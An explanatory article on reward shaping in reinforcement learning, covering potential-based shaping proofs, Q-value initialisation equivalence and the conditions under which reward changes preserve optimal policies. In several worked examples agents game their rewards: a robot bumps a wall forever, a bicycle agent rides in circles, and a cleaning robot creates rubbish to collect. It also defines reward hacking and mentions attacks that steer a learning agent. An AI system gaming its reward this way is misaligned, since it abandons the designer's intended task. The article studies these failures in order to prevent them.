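# When changing an agent's rewards or environment provably preserves its intended objective

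## Agents, rewards and what counts as preserving an objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards instead of being told what to do in each situation. The agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models.

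The reward that states a task most exactly is often hard to learn from. A robot rewarded only for finishing a job, for example, may take extremely long to get its first nonzero reward if it starts out acting at random (Devidze, 2024, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). Designers therefore add hints, give rewards earlier, bring in another judge or rearrange the agent's surroundings, but any of these can also change which behaviour scores best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one family of hints, called potential-based shaping, is safe in this respect. It assigns a number to every situation and rewards the agent for the change in that number. Researchers have since asked whether many other changes are safe. The answers depend on what "safe" means, which takes some formal definitions to state precisely.

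### A robot on six squares

A robot moves on a floor of six squares, in two rows of three. It starts in the bottom-left square and has to bring a parcel to the top-right one. At each step it tries to move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. It receives a reward of 10 for entering the top-right square, which ends the task, and 0 for every other move.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of such tasks. An MDP has a set of states (here, the six squares) and a set of actions (the four moves). Its transition function, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each move on this floor has a certain outcome, which would not be true if the floor were slippery. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step from state s to state s′ by action a. "Markov" means that the next state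 depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The classic results also assume that the agent can see which state it is in.

The last ingredient is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that reaches the goal in three moves collects its 10 on the third and has a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A zigzag route (up, right, down, right, up) that crosses every square takes five moves and has a return of 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. A robot that pushes against the wall forever gets 0.

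A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Even here there are 4⁵ = 1,024 policies that never randomise, because the robot has four choices in each of the five squares where it still has to act. We compare policies by their expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the policy and the dynamics.

Two further functions break the expected return down by state. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible behaviour, which an asterisk marks, they satisfy

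Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)] and V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a,

where E denotes the average over possible next states. One can fill in the floor by working backwards from the goal. The two squares next to it have value 10, the two squares behind those have value 9, and the start has value 8.1. At the start, moving up and moving right both have a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Pushing against the wall wastes a step, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

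An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher Q*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy optimal if it takes only optimal actions in every state. This is slightly stricter than requiring the highest expected return. A robot that always goes up and then along the top row earns 8.1 regardless of its policy for the bottom-right square, because it never goes there. If its policy is to push against the wall in that square, it still earns the maximum from the usual start, but the policy fails the strict definition because the robot would earn less than it could if it started in that square. Four of the 1,024 deterministic policies are optimal by the strict definition, because actions tie at the start and in the bottom-middle square. Policies that randomise among the tied actions are also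 optimal.

### What a designer can change

The feedback environment is everything outside the agent that determines the feedback it learns from. A designer can change five parts of it:

- Reward values. A parent raises the pay for washing up from one pound to two. The robot's prize goes from 10 to 20.
- Reward timing. An employer pays the yearly bonus in monthly instalments. The robot gets part of its 10 at the halfway point.
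- The judge, meaning whoever or whatever assigns the reward. A school sends its exam papers to an outside examiner instead of the class teacher. A camera takes over from a person in confirming deliveries.
- The agent's observations. A restaurant does not tell its waiters which guest is the inspector. The robot loses the sensor that shows which row it is in.
- The transition dynamics. A speed bump changes what happens to a driver who keeps a foot on the accelerator. Someone waxes the floor, and the robot slides two squares at a time.

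These changes affect different parts of the model. New values and new timing alter R. A new judge replaces R with another function, perhaps one that a program has learned from people's ratings. A robot that cannot tell the rows apart no longer sees the state, so its task becomes partially observable. Waxing the floor leaves R as written but alters the transition function, so the same action may now earn a different reward. Skalse and Abate note that averaging R(s, a, s′) over the next states always gives a simpler reward that depends only on s and a and has identical returns, but the two rewards are equivalent only for one particular transition function.

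Designers can also change several parts at once. Devidze describes work on attacks in which the attacker jointly optimises new rewards and new dynamics to steer a learning agent towards a chosen policy.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sorts methods by what they do to the task's own reward. Some add a term to it, some replace it, some reassign it across time steps or goals, and some leave it alone and change something else, such as the choice of training tasks. The classic invariance theorems apply directly only when the designer adds a term. If the designer replaces the reward, there may be no original reward left to compare against. In that case, "the objective stayed the same" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the new reward relates to the task.

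### Four meanings of "preserved"

Suppose a comparison is possible and a designer has changed the robot's reward. The table gives the returns from the start square under the original reward and four altered versions. A "bump" is a push against the wall in the start square.

| Policy | Original reward | Prize of 20 | +0.7 per bump | +0.1 for moving up from the start | +1 per bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
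| Three moves, first one up | 8.10 | 16.20 | 8.10 | 8.20 | 8.10 |
| Three moves, first one right | 8.10 | 16.20 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| Zigzag, five moves | 6.56 | 13.12 | 6.56 | 6.66 | 6.56 |
| Bump forever | 0 | 0 | 7.00 | 0 | 10.00 |

**The whole policy ordering stays the same.** Doubling the prize doubles every return, so it doesn't change which of two policies has the higher return. Any change of policy that raises the return under the new reward therefore also raises it under the old one. This matters because agents often stop short of the best policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, do not assume that an agent finds an optimum, because training is erratic and a better optimiser can change behaviour suddenly. They therefore call a stand-in reward hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under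 the other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, likewise suggest that preserving the entire ordering may be prudent when the learning algorithm is not guaranteed to reach the optimum.

**The set of optimal policies stays the same.** A bonus of 0.7 per bump passes this test. Bumping once and then taking a quick route yields 0.7 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.99, just under the 8.1 for taking a quick route immediately, so the quick routes remain the only optimal ones. But the bonus changes the ranking of the suboptimal policies. A robot that bumps forever now collects 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7, which is more than the zigzag earns, even though the zigzag delivers the parcel and the bumping robot never will. An agent that learns an optimal policy will still take a quick route, but one that has discovered only bumping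 and the zigzag will choose to bump forever.

The 0.7 bonus is also safe only because the prize happens to be large enough. If the prize were 8, the quick routes would be worth 6.48 and endless bumping would be optimal. A designer who does not know the task's rewards in advance would want an added term that preserves the optimal set for every possible starting reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) contains a short proof that any such term also preserves the ordering of policies. The term must preserve the optimal set when the starting reward is zero everywhere, and all policies are optimal under that reward. All policies must therefore be optimal under the added term alone, so they all earn the same amount from it. Adding the same amount to every policy's return cannot change their order. So the distinction between preserving the optimal set and preserving the ordering matters only for changes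 tailored to one task.

**Every newly optimal policy was already optimal.** Giving the robot a reward of 0.1 for moving up from the start breaks the tie between the quick routes, so it now has to go up first, which was already one of the best choices. This guarantee rules out the classic loophole, in which the top-scoring behaviour under the new reward is bad under the old one. However, some policies that were optimal can stop being optimal. That is usually harmless if the designer needs only one good policy, but an observer who inferred the task from the robot's behaviour would wrongly conclude that going up matters.

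To preserve the objective, a reward change must not make any new policies optimal, and keeping the old ones optimal is not enough. At a bonus of exactly 0.81 per bump, every policy that was optimal remains so, but bumping forever ties with the quick routes at 8.1, and the agent may learn either. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, says that good policies for the modified reward should also be good for the original. Devidze starts with the same one-way condition but then restates it as leaving the set of optimal policies unchanged, which is a stronger requirement.

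**The policy the agent learns is nearly as good as the best one.** Regret measures how far the learned policy's expected return falls below the best policy's, both under the original reward. Suppose a robot has learned a quick route but still bumps into the wall one time in ten when it is at the start. Its return is about 8.01, and its regret of 0.09 is roughly one per cent of the distance between the best and worst possible returns. The figure is 19 per cent for the zigzag and 100 per cent for the robot that earns 1 per bump and learns to bump forever.

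A bound on regret allows only loopholes that lose little return under the original reward, so it suits rewards that are only approximately right. Skalse and Abate construct distances between reward functions that give such a bound. If the new reward rates one policy at least as highly as another, switching to that policy lowers the return under the original reward by at most a constant times the distance times the range of possible returns. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, so the strictest meaning of "preserved" is the zero-error case of the most lenient one.

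An agent that reaches an optimum of the changed reward has zero regret under any of the three exact guarantees, but none of them ensures that the agent reaches one. Bahrpeyma stresses that invariance results describe the solutions of a task, not the course of learning, so a change can preserve every optimal policy and still make training slower. Devidze treats the informativeness of a reward, meaning how much it speeds up learning, as a separate property that a designer has to check.

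### The reward the designer started from

All of these guarantees compare a changed reward with an original one and assume that the original is correct. In Bahrpeyma's formulation, the agent trains on the task reward plus an added term but is evaluated on the task reward alone.

Suppose the designer of the six-square floor wanted the robot to sweep every square on its way to the goal. The zigzag would then be the best route, since it is the shortest one that covers the floor. But the reward of 10 for arriving ranks it below three routes that leave squares unswept. A change that preserves this ordering keeps the zigzag below them, and if a change adds no new optimal routes, a fully trained robot will not take the zigzag. Devidze retells a textbook case with the same structure, in which a robot rewarded for collecting rubbish earns the most by creating more rubbish to collect. If that is the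 starting reward, a change that provably preserves optimal policies also keeps littering optimal.

There is one partial exception. Suppose the designer wanted a quick delivery that avoids the top-middle square, where the floor is wet. Only one of the three quick routes does so (right, right, up), and the original reward ties it with the other two. An order-preserving change must keep that tie, but a small bonus for moving right along the bottom row breaks it in favour of the dry route. The bonus adds no new optima, so the robot does what the designer meant. This works only because the designer knew about the wet floor and the right behaviour was already among the optimal ones. The sweeping robot fails the second condition, so no such bonus would help, and its designer would have to replace the reward.

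## Adding differences of a potential: the basic guarantee

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. They rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away. According to Bahrpeyma, this failure motivated the theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published a year later.

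Klassen's lecture slides give a numerical example of the mistake. Four cells in a row lead to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step from the fourth cell into the goal, which gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward from one cell to the next. Stepping forward and back gave a total of −2 before the bonus. It now gives (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat it indefinitely.

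The designer can fix this by subtracting as much for a step back as they add for a step forward. They assign the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four cells and 9 to the goal, then add the change in this number to the reward at every step. A step forward still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3, so the loop yields (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, as it did under the original rewards.

| Behaviour, starting in the first cell | Original reward | +3 per forward step | Change in the cell's number |
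|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward and one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten such loops, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

In the last column, both routes to the goal earn 9 more than they did originally, because both start in a cell numbered 0 and end at a goal numbered 9, and the rewards added and subtracted along any detour cancel out. Under the one-way bonus, every extra loop raises the total, so there is no best policy.

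The same mistake also makes modern algorithms fail. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show that a bonus that rewards getting closer to the goal but doesn't penalize moving away gives a positive total reward around any loop on which the distance to the goal varies. They then trained agents to cross small grids using PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells earned about 2 in discounted reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal, and the trained agents went round in loops in almost every test episode.

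### The theorem

The numbers on the cells are an example of a potential function, written Φ. Potential-based shaping adds the following reward to a step from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ appears because the agent reaches s′ one step later, when rewards count for less. In the corridor, γ is 1, so F is the change in potential.

Ng and colleagues proved that if the designer adds such an F to the reward, every optimal policy of the changed task is also optimal in the original one, and vice versa. This holds for any potential, including a useless one, and for any dynamics and any original reward. The designer needs to know neither of these, but does have to use the same γ in F that the agent uses to discount its rewards. If γ is 1, Ng and colleagues also assume that every policy sooner or later reaches a final state in which no further rewards are available.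 The potential has to stay fixed during training, and it must be zero wherever an episode ends. (The corridor meets this last condition once we subtract 9 from every number, which leaves the differences unchanged.)

### Why the added rewards cannot change the ranking

One proof adds up the extra rewards along a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

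The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and with the term for every later state except the last. After T steps, this telescoping sum leaves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential stays within some fixed range. If the episode ends, the first term is zero because the final state has zero potential. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did afterwards.

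The robot on six squares can serve as a check. Let the potential of each square be minus the number of moves from there to the goal, so that it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, three of the robot's policies collect these extra rewards:

| Policy | Extra reward at each step | Discounted sum | Original return | New return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick route | 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 3 | 8.10 | 11.10 |
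| Zigzag | 1.2, 1.1, −0.8, 1.1, 1 | 3 | 6.56 | 9.56 |
| Bump into the wall forever | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, … | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |

Bahrpeyma points out that a loop can earn shaping reward, although the theorem is sometimes summarised as saying that it can't. The bumping robot, for example, receives 0.3 for every push against the wall. But all three policies collect exactly 3 in total, so the robot gains no advantage over the others by continuing to push. It receives the same total through endless small rewards that they receive through a few larger ones.

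The other proof, which Klassen's slides set out in full, works with the values of states and actions. It starts from the equations for Q* and V* in the original task, which combine into a single one called the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the average, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again:

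Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F, so the line is the Bellman equation of the changed task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. This equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) is the optimal Q-function of the changed task. In each state, the same amount Φ(s) is subtracted from the value of every action, so the optimal actions don't change.

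The same shift applies to policies that are not optimal. If V(s) is the value of some policy under the original reward, its value under the shaped reward is V(s) − Φ(s), with the same Φ(s) for every policy. Shaping therefore doesn't change the difference in value between any two policies that start in the same state. The zigzag's value is 1.54 lower than the quick route's both before and after shaping. If the starting state is random, every policy's value shifts by the average potential of the starting states, so the differences still don't change.

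Potential-based shaping thus preserves the ordering of all policies, not only the set of optimal ones. If a policy falls short of the best return on the shaped task, it falls short of the best return on the original task by the same absolute amount.

### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based terms are in one sense the only safe additions. For any set of states, set of actions and discount factor, if no potential can produce the added reward F, then there are dynamics and an original reward for which no optimal policy of the changed task is optimal in the original one. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reprints the exact statement.

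In a simple example, there are two states, A and B, and γ is 0.9. In A the agent can stay or go to B, while in B every action takes it back to A. The original reward is 1 for each step of staying in A and 0 for everything else, so the agent should stay in A forever, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 for going from A to B and nothing for any other step. Starting from A, an agent that shuttles between the two states collects 3 on every second step, which is worth 3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8. Shuttling is now the only optimal policy, even though it earns nothing under the original reward.

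The designer's only mistake was leaving out a bonus for staying in A. If A has a potential of about −15.8 and B about −14.2, the shaping formula gives exactly 3 for going to B and 0 for coming back, as the designer's bonus does, but it also gives about 1.58 for staying in A. With that included, staying is worth 25.8 and shuttling 15.8, so staying is better by 10, the same margin as under the original rewards.

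By the converse, each added reward that is not potential-based does damage in at least one task, but that may not be the designer's task. If staying in A had earned a reward of 2 from the beginning, it would have been worth 20, and the bonus of 3 for going to B would have done no harm. Likewise, the bonus for bumping on the six-square floor was safe only when the prize was large enough. Ng and colleagues limited the converse to designers who make no further assumptions about the task, though Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes read it as a proof that every useful hint must be potential-based. A designer who knows the dynamics has other safe options, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues later characterised the full set.

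A designer who doesn't know what the competing policies earn can't check whether a one-way bonus is small enough to be harmless, so the converse is still a strong reason to use a potential.

### Choosing the potential

Since adding a potential does not change the ranking of policies, the designer can choose one purely for its effect on learning. Ng and colleagues pointed out that the optimal value function V* would be an especially good choice. The shaped task then has an optimal value of V*(s) − V*(s) = 0 in every state, so the agent has nothing left to learn about the distant future.

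On the six-square floor, V* is 8.1 at the start, 9 two moves from the goal, 10 next to the goal and 0 at the goal. With these values as the potential, the first move of a quick route earns 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. The second also earns 0, and the third earns the prize of 10 minus a potential of 10, which is also 0. A push against the wall at the start earns −0.81, and a step back from the top-middle square to the top-left one earns −1.9. Because every correct move earns 0 and every mistake earns less than 0, a robot that looked only at its next reward could act optimally.

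A designer who knew V* would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential has to be a rough estimate of V*. The experiments in the 1999 paper tested how rough it can be. Ng and colleagues used a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that an attempted step towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so an agent 8 squares away needs about 10 steps and the value of its position is about −10. Their potential was therefore minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half of this potential, which is a poor estimate of the value but still increases towards the goal. Both versions sped up learning, the full one more than the halved one.

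A second grid required the agent to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the state has to include which flags the agent already holds, since the right direction depends on it. The simpler of two potentials counted only completed subgoals. With t as the estimated number of steps to the goal and n subgoals complete, it was

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The task has five stages, and the 0.5 reflects the assumption that the agent is on average halfway through its current stage. So an agent with two flags has two and a half stages left and a potential of −t/2. This potential contains no information about where the next flag is, but it still helped, and a more finely tuned estimate helped more.

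### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, one estimate for each state-action pair, and update an entry after every step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on such an algorithm as changing its initial Q-values.

Wiewiora compares two agents that use Q-learning. The first starts with some table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The second receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s), so the potential is already in its table. After a step with reward r, each agent changes its estimate for (s, a) in proportion to an error, which is the new evidence minus the old estimate. For the shaped agent the error is

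r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

As long as the second agent's table exceeds the first one's by exactly Φ, its error is

r + γ max (Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

These are the same expression, so if the tables differ by Φ before a step, both agents make the same correction and the tables still differ by Φ after it. They differ by Φ at the start, so by induction they differ by Φ throughout training.

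The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, because adding Φ(s) to all of those values does not change the differences between them. This covers the greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value; the ε-greedy rule, which occasionally takes a random action instead; and the softmax rule, which turns differences between Q-values into probabilities.

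The proof assumes that the potential does not change and that both agents keep their estimates in a table, use the same learning rate and have the same sequence of experiences. Wiewiora notes that the proof extends from Q-learning to Sarsa (the family of algorithms that Randløv and Alstrøm used for their bicycle) and to related methods. Bahrpeyma warns against applying it to neural networks without further argument. In a network, correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, and the size of the estimates can affect training even when the differences between them are the same.

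For small tasks where the agent keeps its value estimates in a table, Wiewiora advises initializing the table with the potential instead of adding shaping rewards. When a neural network supplies the estimates, there is no table to initialize, so shaping may still be easier.

The equivalence also explains how a potential that preserves the optimal policy can still slow learning. In tasks where the agent must reach a goal, earlier work had shown that the search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting estimates are below the true values. Estimates that start too high keep the agent trying new actions, because each action it tries turns out worse than expected. The time to find the goal then grows only polynomially if the environment has no randomness. A potential shifts the starting estimates, so a badly chosen one can move them from above the true values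 to below them.

### The same optimum, learned quickly or not at all

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that even the ideal potential can fail if the agent's starting estimates are wrong. They used V* as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the starting value, which was the same for every entry in the agent's table. With a starting value of 1 or −1, the agent had not learned a good route after 100,000 steps. With 0, it learned one quickly, but its performance took longer to settle. A starting value 0.01 away from zero removed that problem. An agent that starts at 1 gets less than it estimated from every action, including the best one, so it has to try all of them many times. One that starts at −1 may keep choosing the first tolerable action it tries.

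Their explanation is based on the agent's first update. If every estimate in the table starts at Q₀, trying an action raises its estimate when the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it when the reward is smaller. A raised estimate makes the agent repeat the action. For the potential to guide the agent from the start, the shaped reward should therefore be above this threshold for steps that increase Φ and below it for other steps.

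The six-square robot breaks this rule when its potential is minus the number of remaining moves. If its table starts at zero, the threshold is zero, but a push against the wall at the start earns 0.3. A robot that happens to bump first will rate bumping above the actions it has not tried and will bump again. If it keeps exploring, it eventually learns a quick route, as the theorem allows, but the shaping slows its learning. Adding 3 to the potential of every square except the goal removes the reward for standing still without changing the ranking of policies. The start then has a potential of 0, so bumping there earns 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the first two moves of a quick route earn 0.9 and 0.8.

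Adding a constant c to the potential changes the reward of every step by −(1 − γ)c, except the last step of an episode, where the change is −c. Müller and Kudenko choose the constant to offset both the agent's starting estimates and any fixed reward the task gives per step. They tested this on a grid with three different starting estimates. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps whenever the constant matched the starting estimate, and in no other case. When each step gave a reward of −1, the matching constant was again the only one that worked, though some runs still failed. The −c on the last step drew some agents back to the place where a time limit had once cut off an episode.

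Adding a constant to the potential also matters in deep reinforcement learning, where designers cannot easily set the initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko trained DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on two standard control problems. For each problem, they compared potentials that differed only by a constant, so all of them ranked the states the same way. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, each step gives a reward of −1, and the potential was the car's speed. Only two of the constants they tried produced agents that reliably solved the task. The better one raised the reward for each step by 1, which offset the −1 and, at γ = 0.99, meant subtracting 100 from the potential. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and receives a reward of 1 per step. Agents trained with constants that lowered this reward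 or left it unchanged did better than an agent without shaping, while those trained with constants that raised it could barely balance the pole.

The shape of the potential also matters. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained PPO agents on a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line of lava with one safe opening. They compared no shaping with two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest path through the opening. They scored each run by its average success rate over training, where 1 would mean success from the first episode. Agents scored 0.56 without shaping, 0.45 with the straight-line potential and 0.84 with the shortest-path potential. The difference between no shaping and the straight-line potential was within the noise. Most of the unshaped agents' failures came from not finding the opening, and the straight-line potential doesn't indicate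 where it is.

On an easier grid with a wall instead of lava, unshaped agents already learned the task almost perfectly, so shaping could help little. But when the agents saw only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten unshaped runs succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward for standing still that a negative potential produces, as it does for the bumping robot. They added a constant to turn this reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed. Müller and Kudenko's correction therefore does not prevent every failure, and the cause of these loops is unknown.

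Robotics offers a different reason to use potentials. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. They gave it three hints, which were to keep its torso upright, its body 0.60 metres above the ground and its legs aligned. Each hint was a score based on the robot's posture. In one version, they added the score itself to the reward at every step, which is common practice in robotics. In another, they used the score as a potential and rewarded changes in it. A third version had no hints.

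All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, though the potential-based one learned slightly faster and finished marginally higher. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, against 1.91 for the version that rewarded the hints directly and 2.03 for the one without hints. The versions differed more when Jeon and colleagues multiplied the weight of each hint by factors from 0.1 to 10. With direct rewards, a heavily weighted hint dominated the robot's behaviour. For example, a robot that earns a large reward for staying upright runs badly, because running involves leaning and swaying. With the potential-based version, performance changed far less. Even at the normal weights, robots given direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly what the hint specified, while those with the potential-based version settled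 at 0.639. The potential-based version therefore makes it less important to find the right weight, as one would expect if the hint does not alter the objective.

Strictly speaking, though, the theorem does not cover this experiment. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so Jeon and colleagues paid Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent continued to discount its rewards with γ = 0.99. A little algebra gives the size of the departure:

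Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is a proper shaping reward. The remainder is a direct reward of one per cent of the score at every step, and it can change which policy is best. Even at ten times the normal weight, the remainder is only a tenth of the original score, so the robot had far less to gain from pursuing the hint for its own sake than when it was rewarded with the score itself.

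## Every reward change that leaves the best behaviour the same

A designer can safely add potential-based terms without knowing anything about the task. Knowing the task's dynamics allows more changes, and Skalse and colleagues described all of them in their 2023 paper on invariance. They studied how much an observer can infer about a reward from behaviour or people's comparisons, which is limited because different rewards can produce the same evidence. Their results apply to one fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and an agent that can see its state.

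Most of the examples use a small task with three states. A robot at a depot can wait, which earns 1, or attempt a delivery. An attempt takes it to the customer's door with probability 0.8, which earns 5, or into a ditch with probability 0.2, which earns nothing. From the door or the ditch, its only move is back to the depot for no reward. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 10. An attempt earns 0.8 × 5 = 4 on average and the round trip takes two steps, so attempting deliveries forever is worth 4 / (1 − 0.81), or about 21.1. The best policy is therefore to attempt a delivery whenever the robot is at the depot.

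### Scaling, redistribution and masking

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as doubling the prize did on the six-square floor. It keeps the whole ranking of policies. Adding the same number to every reward is also safe in a task that never ends, like the delivery task, but this amounts to shaping with a constant potential.

S′-redistribution changes how the reward for an action depends on the next state, while keeping the action's average reward the same. The designer could give the robot a reward of 0 at the door and 20 in the ditch. The average reward for an attempt is still 0.2 × 20 = 4, so every policy has the same expected return. The robot has no action that makes the ditch more likely, so it behaves the same under both rewards, although someone reading the new one would conclude that the designer wants the robot in the ditch. The two rewards are equivalent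 only for these dynamics. On an icy road where 40 per cent of attempts end in the ditch, the average reward for an attempt would be 3 under the old reward and 8 under the new one.

S′-redistribution also lets the designer assign any reward to an outcome that has probability zero. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and colleagues proved that S′-redistribution leaves the whole Q-function unchanged, and that no other reward change does. Redistribution can still affect learning, because an agent that receives 20 on one attempt in five needs more attempts to estimate the average than one that receives 5 on four attempts in five. It also matters to agents that weigh risk as well as average return, which these theorems do not cover.

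Masking changes rewards in places the agent can't get to. Suppose a robot works in an office, and the building has a locked cellar that no action leads to. The reward function gives 1 for calling for help in the cellar and 0 for sitting still there, and the designer swaps the two. No run that starts in the office includes either reward, so every policy keeps its return. But under the strict definition, an optimal policy must also take the best action in the cellar, so the swap changes which policies are optimal. This would matter if someone carried the robot downstairs. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring distances between rewards, avoids the complication by removing unreachable states from the model.

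### The function Ψ

All of these changes preserve the ranking of policies by their return from the usual start. If the designer cares only about which actions are best, a much larger set of changes is available. Skalse and colleagues call the change from a reward R₁ to a reward R₂ an optimality-preserving transformation if there is a function Ψ, assigning a number to each state, such that for every state s and action a

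E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. They proved that two rewards have the same set of optimal policies, in the strict sense, if and only if they are related in this way.

The proof first shows that Ψ must be the optimal value function of R₂. Every state has at least one optimal action under R₁, so at least one action reaches equality and none exceeds it. Ψ(s) is therefore the largest value of the left-hand side over all actions. This is the Bellman equation for R₂, and its only solution is the optimal value function. The actions that reach equality are then the optimal actions under R₂, and by the definition they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if two rewards share their optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ satisfies the condition.

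A designer can also use the definition to construct new rewards. They first pick any number as the new value of each state. Each optimal action must then have an average reward of exactly Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)], and every other action can have any average reward below that. For the delivery robot, suppose the designer picks 0 for the depot and 10 for both the door and the ditch. An attempt must now earn 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9, and the trip back must earn 10. Waiting can earn anything below 0, say −0.5. Attempting deliveries forever is still better than waiting forever, even though setting out earns far less than waiting, because the discounted 10 for coming back offsets the −9. Attempting forever is worth 0, and waiting forever is worth −5.

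All that remains of the original rewards of 1, 5 and 0 is that attempting is better than waiting. To follow the whole recipe, the designer has to know the best action in every state, and a designer who knows that has little reason to train an agent.

Smaller changes require less knowledge. If the designer changes only the rewards for inferior actions, Ψ stays the same. The reward for waiting can be lowered without limit, but it has to stay below about 2.1, where waiting becomes as good as delivering. On the six-square floor, the 0.7 bonus for bumping was a change of this kind. The 0.81 bonus broke the condition because bumping reached equality even though it had not been optimal. The bonus for moving up broke it because moving right, which had been optimal, no longer reached equality.

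A natural-looking change to the rewards can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose a designer compresses large rewards by taking the square root of every reward, which keeps them in the same order. One action earns 1 for certain, and another earns 3 or 0 with equal probability, so the second is better, with an average of 1.5. After the compression, the second action averages about 0.87 and the first still earns 1, so the first is now better. Skalse and colleagues note that changes that keep only the order of individual rewards do not, in general, preserve optimal policies.

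### When the whole ranking survives

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves the corresponding theorem for the full policy ordering. If every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

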